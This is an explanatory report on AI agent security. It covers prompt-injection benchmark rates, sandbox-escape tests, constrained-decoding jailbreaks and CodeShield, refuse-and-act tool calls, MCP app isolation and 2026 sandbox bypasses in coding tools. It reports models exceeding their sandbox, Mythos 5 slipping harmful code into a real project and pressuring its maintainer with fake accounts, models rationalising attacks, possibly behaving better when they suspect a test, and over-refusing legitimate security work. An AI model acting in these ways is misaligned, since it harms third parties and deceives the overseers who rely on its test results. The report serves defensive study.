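Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, had rates of 2.09% on the coding test and 5.5% on Gray Swan's. Anthropic has since cut the first to about a fifth of what it was and the second to well under half. Red Hat's objection to instruction ranking rested on a best result of around 95%. Most of these results beat that, though OpenAI's result on indirect attacks is not much better. Sol failed on indirect attacks about 75 times as often as on direct ones, and the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did only slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

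The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each developer wrote its own attacks. It also matters a great deal whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed and each scenario gets 200 attempts, attackers average about 0.8 successes per scenario. If attackers succeed in 0.41% of scenarios after all 200 attempts, they get through in about one scenario in 240, which is far better for the defender.

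The rate also depends on the software around the model, because a test that leaves a product's filters on measures the filters along with the training. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so it's safest to treat the zero rate for browsing as a result for the whole product. The same model might do worse in an application whose developer added no filters.

All of these models have successors, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In its November reports, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against Astra and 5.7% against Neon. Those attempts test refusal, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle planted instructions.

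PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, against planted instructions. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor, a security vendor with an obvious interest in finding vulnerabilities, says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack against Carbon has succeeded. If the claim is right, Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks and failed only when the test was harder.

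### What a zero rules out

A clean test result also can't rule out a low rate of successful attacks. Suppose planted instructions would work in 1% of all browsing scenarios of a certain kind, and a tester picks 129 scenarios at random from the whole set. The model would still have about a 27% chance of a perfect score. If the instructions worked in 2.3% of scenarios, that chance would fall to about 5%. A clean result on 129 scenarios is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 2.3%, but weak evidence that it is much lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 clean scenarios.

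That calculation favors the developer because it assumes that attackers will stick to scenarios like those in the test. Adaptive testing, in which the attacker studies a defense and adjusts to it, has repeatedly broken defenses that looked nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks. This is why the 200 adaptive attempts in the Fable 5 test are better evidence than a much longer list of old attacks, and why TechRepublic warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

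The Decoder notes that OpenAI shares David C's doubt that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Developers make similarly modest claims in their own documents. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists model training as one of several mitigations, alongside runtime safeguards and monitoring after launch. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note explaining that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

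### Reaching outside a weak sandbox

Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Such rates are better evidence about everyday use than injection rates are, because nobody is searching for the worst case.

Anthropic tests whether its models will exploit a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which was released five months before Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

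*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Siren gives the model a routine task in a leaky sandbox and puts something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but behave in misaligned ways afterwards far less often than earlier models did. The 3.1% probably counts something narrower than reaching outside, such as using what the model finds there. A company that wants its agents never to reach outside the sandbox should plan around the rate of a fifth to a third.

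The scenarios are meant to be tempting, so an agent fixing a typo in a well-built sandbox will presumably overstep much less often. Simple changes to the model's setup also lower the rate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, tuning the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, and giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses. Such measures reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. At best, that would cut a rate of one in three to a little over 1%.

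The first of these measures relies on trained behaviour. In some cases, the model evidently overstepped because nobody had told it where the boundary was.

### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the filters that Anthropic puts around its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four other incidents to test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet.

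In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed. The model's reasoning treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by replaying the moment before it. On long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They gave the model each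 edited summary and let it continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions in place.

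An explicit ban worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. That is still high for a flat prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits normally appear in the developer's or user's instructions. Training gives those instructions more weight, so a ban there might work better still.

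Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. This gap between answers and actions depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. It is still a serious problem for anyone who tests a model by interviewing it. A company could get sensible answers about hundreds of risky commands and still learn little about which ones the model will run six hours into a difficult task.

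Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning that favours finishing the task. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for Claude Code, though many human developers have one. Every clearly invalid argument they found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call their evidence for the cause indirect because they had no access to training details.

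### The same models on different tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target and a tempting off-limits target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to the off-limits target, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping |
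|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. The score could be very different with an easier target or a more capable model that has the same inclinations.

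Mythos 5 has the worst result here by a wide margin. In June, Anthropic had reported that it had the best score up to then on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. A model can therefore be excellent at resisting injected instructions and still act in seriously harmful ways while pursuing its user's goals. Anthropic's general tests didn't predict the result either, since they showed a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

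Two tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite order, so a buyer who saw only one would choose the model that did worse on the other. OpenAI's own test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Sol attacked in 7% of runs and Astra in 32%.

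Astra's reasoning correctly identified its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs on AISI's exercises, so the 32% might not reflect how it behaves when it takes the results to be real. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise as written.

### When a model suspects a test

The measured rate of harmful behaviour can be too high or too low when a model treats its situation as artificial. If it treats its surroundings as a simulation, it may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt, and the test overstates the danger. Models usually behave well when they treat the situation as a possible test of their alignment, which leads the test to understate the danger.

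Some of the best results are in doubt because models may behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, whereas the newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so the sandbox results have the same weakness.

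A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If *s* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* is its rate of misconduct in those runs and *b* is its rate in all the others, then:

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If a hypothetical model identified 90% of its test runs as likely tests, never misbehaved in those, and misbehaved in 10% of the rest, its measured misbehaviour rate would be 1%. In real work that it didn't identify as a likely test, the rate would be 10%. A later version that identified 99% of its test runs as likely tests would score 0.1%, even if it still misbehaved in 10% of the remaining runs.

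The measurements are still useful. Comparing two models on the same test is informative if both show similar levels of suspicion, and a sudden rise in a rate is a good reason to delay a release. For ordinary accidents, a rate from realistic tasks also gives a rough idea of how many to expect, though the range of situations tested limits that estimate. But it can't support a promise that something will never happen. AISI drew that conclusion for its own work after the incident, and now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

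Risk can rise even as the failure rate falls, because companies give better models more power. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure, which training and safeguards have steadily reduced, from the damage one could do, which grows with capability and access. If an agent fails a tenth as often as its predecessor but each failure does twenty times as much damage, the expected loss doubles. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find unexpected ways around restrictions.

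### The cost of refusing security work

A developer can lower almost any rate of harmful output by making the model refuse more, but the extra refusals often hinder people who defend systems. A security tester usually has to exploit a flaw to confirm that it is real, and the code for that can be identical to an attacker's.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 legitimate security requests and 10 malicious ones, and refuses 5% of the legitimate requests and 90% of the malicious ones. It stops nine attackers and turns away 50 defenders, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. Halving the refusal rate for legitimate requests would help 25 defenders, while refusing every malicious request would stop only one more attacker.

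Anthropic saw this trade-off with Claude Sonnet 5. On security-related test cases in Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, as one would expect if the newer model understands requests better.

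Anthropic now makes part of this decision outside the model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers around it block high-risk security tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). According to Pogorelec, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Organizations that do such work can apply for Mythos.

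The classifiers make mistakes too. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. In September, it acknowledged that they still blocked some benign security work. In early testing, security blocks fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

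The arrangement gets around a limit on what training can do. When someone says they have a bank's permission to test its systems, the model has only that claim to go on, and an attacker can say the same thing. Anthropic can check the applicant's identity and employer before granting access.

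## What happens to refusals when the output format is fixed

A refusal helps only if the model can express it and the application acts on it. Models mostly learn to refuse in ordinary prose, and a strict schema usually doesn't allow it. A developer who fixes the format to make an application safer can therefore prevent the model from refusing.

If a customer-service chatbot can only pick one of three prewritten actions, and none of them is declining, it can't refuse a customer who asks for somebody else's home address. In this case, the customer just lands on an irrelevant page. The problem is worse when the model can only output a program or a database query, because the application will run whatever the model writes.

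*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a harmless version of this problem. When researchers used constrained decoding to make small models choose a tool from a fixed list, formatting errors disappeared. But one model's score on a reliability test fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list made it more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable.

### Forms without a "don't know" option

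*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how output format affects honesty. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. The honest answer was that they couldn't tell. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in a form where every field needed a real value. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction.

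| Model | Prose | Form with a way to decline | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly honest until the form had no place for an honest answer. Haiku scored 0% on the last form because, in all 40 trials, it ignored the form and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in. These answers were honest, but a program expecting a completed form would treat them as a malfunction.

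Adding a way to decline worked well only for GPT-5.5 and Opus. All nine open-weight models still invented reactions in at least 60% of trials. Usman also enforced the format on five of them with constrained decoding. The option to decline was always among the permitted tokens, but the models never used it in the fields that described the reaction. A developer therefore has to provide the option and test whether the model uses it.

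The type of field also matters. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the model had to pick the customer's mood from a list, it made up a mood in all 20 trials. It never made up a customer quote, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

Fields limited to a short list of values are the safest against prompt injection, but they also keep a model from expressing doubt. Adding a "cannot tell" value weakens security very little. On a list of eight categories, adding a ninth raises the most information an attacker can pass through the field from three bits to about 3.2.

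### How OpenAI and Anthropic signal a refusal

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a separate place for refusals. If the model declines for safety reasons, its explanation goes into a value called "refusal" instead of the schema's fields. An application that receives a response should therefore do three things in order:

1. Check whether a length limit or content filter cut the response short, and if so, treat it as incomplete.
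2. Check for a refusal, and if there is one, show it to the user or handle it separately.
3. Parse the answer and use it only if neither has happened.

The second check is easy to overlook. In an example from the announcement, the refusal has the same "stop" status as a completed answer, so an application that only checks whether the model finished normally would miss the refusal.

The refusal value covers only safety refusals. If a user pastes a poem into a form meant for invoices, the model will still try to fill in the form, and OpenAI warns that it may make things up. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. Its schemas require every field, so developers must explicitly allow empty values. Instructions alone may not be enough. When Usman told six models not to guess, four still invented an answer every time the form required one, though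 this test had only ten trials per model.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also says that refusals take precedence over the schema. The response carries the stop reason "refusal" and may not fit the requested format. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that such responses count as successful requests, so a company that monitors only errors won't notice them. Its sample response contains some text from before the refusal, so a program that runs code as it arrives could run part of an answer that Anthropic then stopped.

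The streaming guide attributes this stop reason to classifiers that monitor the output, and lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. The structured outputs guide doesn't make that distinction, so developers would be wise to test both cases. Google also offers schema-constrained output, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). A developer who switches providers has to review how the application handles refusals, since OpenAI and Anthropic signal them differently.

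Automatic retries can make a missed refusal more serious. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema, and OpenAI recommends validating its output and possibly retrying. A program that doesn't check for refusals might treat one as badly formatted output and resend the request, giving a harmful request another chance to succeed. The added risk is probably modest, because Anthropic finds that repeating a request to the same model usually produces another refusal.

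Anthropic recommends sending refused requests to a different Claude model. This helps users whose harmless requests set off a classifier, but the fallback model's behaviour then determines whether a harmful request succeeds.

### Declining in code with CodeShield

A separate refusal value depends on the software around the model, which a developer who publishes model weights can't control. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested 10 models and found that a format constraint raised harmful completions by more than 30 percentage points on average. They attribute this to safety training that teaches models to decline only in natural language. Their defense, CodeShield, trains a model to prefer its possible responses in this order:

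refusal in prose > harmless code > harmful code

The training uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. Zhang and colleagues assembled 2,000 malicious requests and matched each with a written refusal, a harmful program and five harmless pieces of code drawn at random from a public collection. Some pairs train the model to prefer the refusal to the harmless code, so that it still declines in prose whenever it can. Others train it to prefer harmless code to harmful code, for cases where the output format rules out prose.

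Suppose a model responds to a malicious request with a refusal 98% of the time, harmful code 1.8% of the time and harmless code 0.2% of the time. If the output format rules out refusals and the other two responses keep their proportions, the model will write harmful code 90% of the time. (Real constrained decoding works token by token, so the proportions can shift.) More training on refusals could raise the refusal rate to 99.8% and still leave harmful code nine times as likely as harmless code, whereas CodeShield changes that ratio.

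CodeShield uses many kinds of harmless code as safe responses. Teaching the model only one, such as a fixed piece of code that does nothing, would be simpler, but a format that excludes that response removes the protection. Two of the commercial models already tended to respond this way, and when a test excluded the response, the rate of harmful completions for one of the models rose from 55% to 70%. A format that excluded every kind of harmless code CodeShield uses would probably also exclude much of what a harmful program needs.

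Zhang and colleagues tried CodeShield on three small open-weight models. The table gives the share of malicious requests that produced harmful output when the models could write only code, averaged over two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

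Ordinary refusal training appeared to work much better when the models could answer in prose. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced harmful output for only 5.4% of requests in that setting, so a developer who tested only in prose would have had little reason to expect the 77.4% rate under the fixed format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CodeShield against an attacker who could revise the format up to ten times. The rate of harmful completions ranged from 4.4% to 12.6% across the models and benchmarks, and was higher than before in four of six comparisons. They consider the increase small, but they scored only the last response in each series, and a real attacker could use any of them.

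CodeShield's effect on ordinary coding ability varied by model. The study's other two benchmarks contain harmless programming tasks. The share of these tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3 8B, but rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues credit the 40,000 ordinary coding tasks they included in the training with preserving this ability. They call the overall loss acceptable, though a company that sells a coding assistant might not accept a drop of nearly seven points.

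CodeShield also refuses without any notice, so the application receives valid code unrelated to the request. If the model mistakes an honest request for a malicious one, a coding agent could run an unrelated program and continue as if the step had worked. An explicit refusal is better when the developer controls the application. CodeShield is more useful for models with published weights, because nobody can ensure that the application allows refusals.

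### Refusing and acting in the same response

An agent's response can contain both prose and a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding program to do something. The program may run the call without checking whether the prose contains a refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models harmful requests and a tool that fetched a web page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal. The tool could only read pages, so the calls did little harm by themselves, but it would be dangerous for a model to write a refusal while calling a tool that sends payments.

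In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused in text but still made the forbidden tool call. In one case, a model said it had to follow data protection rules while also requesting patient records it wasn't allowed to access. Even with extra safety instructions, 219 cases remained. The researchers looked for the refusal in the model's final message, so in some cases the model may have made the call first and declined later, which would be no better for the patients. Code that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks in all six models, although the models attempted the calls just as often.

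Warnings can get lost in a similar way. Suppose an employee asks a database assistant for a query that removes inactive customers. The model writes the query and warns that running it will also remove customers with unpaid invoices. If the application extracts only the query from the answer, the employee never sees the warning.

These studies used simulated tools or stored pages, and none documents a real product that discarded a refusal or warning and then ran the code. There seem to be few public reports of such incidents, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a discarded refusal may not cause an error that anyone would investigate. Problems with text that changes after a check are better documented, and researchers have shown that HTML sanitizers can turn harmless markup into active content.

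### Building a refusal into the format

The simplest fix is to include a way for the model to decline in every format. The customer-service chatbot needs a fourth action, "none of these". A form that asks for a database query could begin with a required status field whose values are "answered", "declined" and "cannot tell". OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order the schema lists them, so the model would choose the status before writing any query. The application's code can then ignore the query unless the status is "answered".

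A schema can also require either a query or a reason for declining, but not both, so that a model can't refuse and act in the same structured answer. The rule has to cover everything the application might run, because a refusal in the answer doesn't help if a separate tool call still goes through.

Such a check should treat "Cannot tell" and "Cannot Tell" as the same, because Anthropic warns that Claude may change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list. The reason for declining is free text and might contain markup, so a web application should encode it before displaying it.

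Developers also have to test refusals in the format they deploy. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared how five models responded to requests in ordinary chat and to matching requests when they had tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

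In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. Measurements inside three models suggested that the main cause was the schema format of the tool descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text, the models' internal states differed much more clearly between harmful and harmless requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that much of the change in refusal behaviour appears as soon as a model has a tool available, before anyone tells it to act.

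Pan and colleagues use this result in a safeguard called SafeKeep. The model first judges the request using plain-text descriptions of the tools. If it approves, the agent carries out the task with the usual schemas. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and the success rate of prompt injection fell from 25.6% to 2.5%.

However, training models to refuse in prose can also make them safer as agents. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and found that some of the models also made fewer harmful tool calls while still using the tool for ordinary requests. Some harmful calls remained, and only a test with the tools switched on would have revealed them.

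## How well sandboxes contain output that runs

Some harmful output will get past training, filters and refusals, and a sandbox limits the damage when it runs. Unlike a filter, a sandbox doesn't have to predict what a command will do. When `rm -r "$OUT"` runs, for example, it has to request the deletion of a particular folder, and the operating system can block it. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox explains that the limit holds whatever the model runs, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

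Coding agents need sandboxes more than any other protection because their output has to run. But sandboxes failed repeatedly in 2026, mostly without anyone breaking the sandboxing mechanism.

### Interactive apps inside a chat

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its extension MCP Apps lets a tool return a working web page, such as a hotel map with clickable rooms, as well as text. According to the software company PolicyLayer, MCP Apps became the first official MCP extension in January 2026, and ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code are among the programs that support it. An application that supports MCP Apps runs HTML and JavaScript that an outside company wrote, unlike one that uses A2UI's catalog.

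Browsers keep websites apart by *origin*, which is roughly the site's address. A script from one origin can't read the pages or stored data of another. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, shows how the chat application uses this rule to isolate an app:

1. The chat application opens a frame, which is a page inside the page. If it simply put the app's HTML into an ordinary frame, the app would share the chat's origin. Any script that ran there could read what the chat site had stored in the browser and send it to the app's developer.
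2. Sandboxing the frame takes the shared origin away, so the app can't touch the surrounding conversation page. But a basic sandboxed frame has no usable origin at all. The app can't save anything in the browser, and a shop would forget the customer's basket.
3. The chat application therefore loads the frame from a separate domain, with a different subdomain for each app. The page it loads there is a small wrapper, which puts the app's HTML into a second frame inside the first. The app now has an origin that it shares with neither the chat nor any other app.
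4. A content security policy lists the sites that the app may contact, and the browser blocks the rest.

Loading the app straight from its developer's server would also give it a separate origin, but the chat site's operator would have to add every app developer's domain to the site's own security policy. With the wrapper, the operator only has to list one domain. For Claude, Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* gives a formula that computes the subdomain from the address of the app's server, so the same app gets the same origin each time.

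The app's developer declares the permitted sites in four lists, as Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* defines them. The hotel map might use them like this:

| List | What it permits | For the hotel map |
|---|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | Sending and fetching data | The hotel's booking service |
| `resourceDomains` | Loading scripts, style sheets, images and fonts | The server that stores the room photos |
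| `frameDomains` | Showing another page inside the app | A payment page |
| `baseUriDomains` | Setting the address from which relative links start | Nothing |

Leaving a site the app needs out of the policy usually just breaks the app. Barthelet reports that ChatGPT's developer mode once left the policy off, so some apps worked in testing and failed after release.

A bigger weakness is that the developer who writes the app also writes the lists. A dishonest developer can list a server that collects data, and the browser will allow requests to it. The lists still help, because the chat application can fetch and review an app before showing it, and the app can't later contact a site it didn't list. The policy also controls only where requests go first, and a permitted site may forward them elsewhere, as in EchoLeak.

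Frames don't protect against text that reaches the model. The malicious ChatGPT apps that Wang and colleagues studied affected other apps through the shared conversation, so even perfect separation in the browser wouldn't have stopped them.

### What a command shares with the machine

Browsers isolate web pages by default, but a shell command normally starts with all the permissions of the user who runs it, so someone has to add isolation. Anthropic uses a different isolation method for each of its three main agent products. The methods differ in how much the running code shares with the *host*, the underlying machine.

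| Isolation | Where Anthropic uses it | What the code shares with the host | Delay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shell commands in Claude Code | The kernel, plus the files and network that the rules permit | Very little |
| Container | Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers for claude.ai | The kernel, behind an extra layer called gVisor | Short |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work | The hardware, through a hypervisor, plus the folders the user has shared | A whole system has to boot |

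The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices. An operating-system sandbox limits what the kernel will do for a particular program. An ordinary container gives the program its own set of files but still uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the program escape. gVisor handles many of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a *hypervisor* keeps it apart from the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

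More isolation can make an agent less useful and harder to monitor. Running an agent on Anthropic's servers keeps it from damaging a user's laptop, but also from working on the files there. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, users couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine but kept running agent-written code inside it. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring.

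### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

On the user's own machine, Claude Code and Codex both use an operating-system sandbox, which is Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. The table compares Anthropic's guide from October 2026 with OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off until the user turns it on | On |
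| Where commands may write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | No sites until the user or, in auto mode, a classifier approves one | Off |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | A sandbox built for Windows |
| Read-only parts of the project | Agent settings, shell start-up files and parts of the Git folder | The Git folder and the agent's own settings |

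Codex's sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's is not, so its default protection comes from permission rules and the classifier.

Claude Code's file limits are weakest for reading. Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords. Anthropic supplies no list of secret files, so users have to name any they want to block. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system for Codex, still in beta in July 2026, in which a profile can make all files of a certain kind unreadable anywhere in a project.

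The network limit is stricter. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can connect only to a *proxy*, a program that forwards traffic and checks each destination against the list of permitted sites. Some tools don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to permitted sites. This annoys users, but it is safer than letting those tools bypass the check.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program.

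The main practical benefit of a sandbox is that users see fewer permission requests. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests and paid less attention the more they saw. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%. An agent that used to ask 60 times in an afternoon would now ask about 10 times, and the user might read each request.

### Programs outside that trust the agent's files

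In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven ways to bypass the protections of four coding tools. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox. It wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or trusted its contents.

Code editors make this easy because they automatically run many helpers that read project files. One finds the right version of a programming language, another checks the project's history, and a third starts tasks listed in a settings file. These helpers run with the user's full permissions, and their makers assumed a person had written the files.

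| Product | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Helpers outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written (three findings) | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Agents could reach a background service with wide access to the machine | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A rule approved a command by name and ignored its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
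| Google Antigravity | The sandbox blocked a list of dangerous features and permitted the rest | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Google Antigravity | The editor later ran a settings file the agent had written | The same |

Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines, so it benefits from making these flaws look serious. But the vendors fixed five of the seven, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Two of the causes also occur in command filters. Antigravity's sandbox was a denylist with a gap, and Codex had an overly broad allowlist entry.

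Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of related flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

Claude Code and Codex make some files read-only to address the same danger, because a command that could rewrite the agent's settings could give itself more access. The list of protected files is a denylist, though. Anthropic and OpenAI can protect the files that their own products and a few popular programs trust, but they can't know about every helper a developer has installed.

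A virtual machine doesn't remove the problem if it shares the project folder with the host, because the host's editor still reads the files the agent writes there, even though the agent's code is confined to the virtual machine. Cohen and colleagues recommend applying the sandbox's rules to the helpers too, and asking the user before an agent creates or changes anything that the host runs automatically. Asking is more practical for most developers, who can't easily rebuild their editor, but it brings back some of the questions the sandbox was supposed to eliminate.

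### Network filters that miss traffic

Vercel Sandbox is a service that runs untrusted code in isolated environments, and its customers can restrict which sites the code may contact. In October 2026, the startup AIR disclosed a way to get data past that restriction. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the flaw involved how servers check digital certificates. The sandbox contacted only a permitted server, but that server could then contact a forbidden one.

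AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. AIR said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

Vercel gives code in the sandbox unrestricted internet access by default. The flaw let code get around restrictions, so it only mattered to customers who had set them. Customers who don't need the network can block it completely, which leaves no permitted server to misuse.

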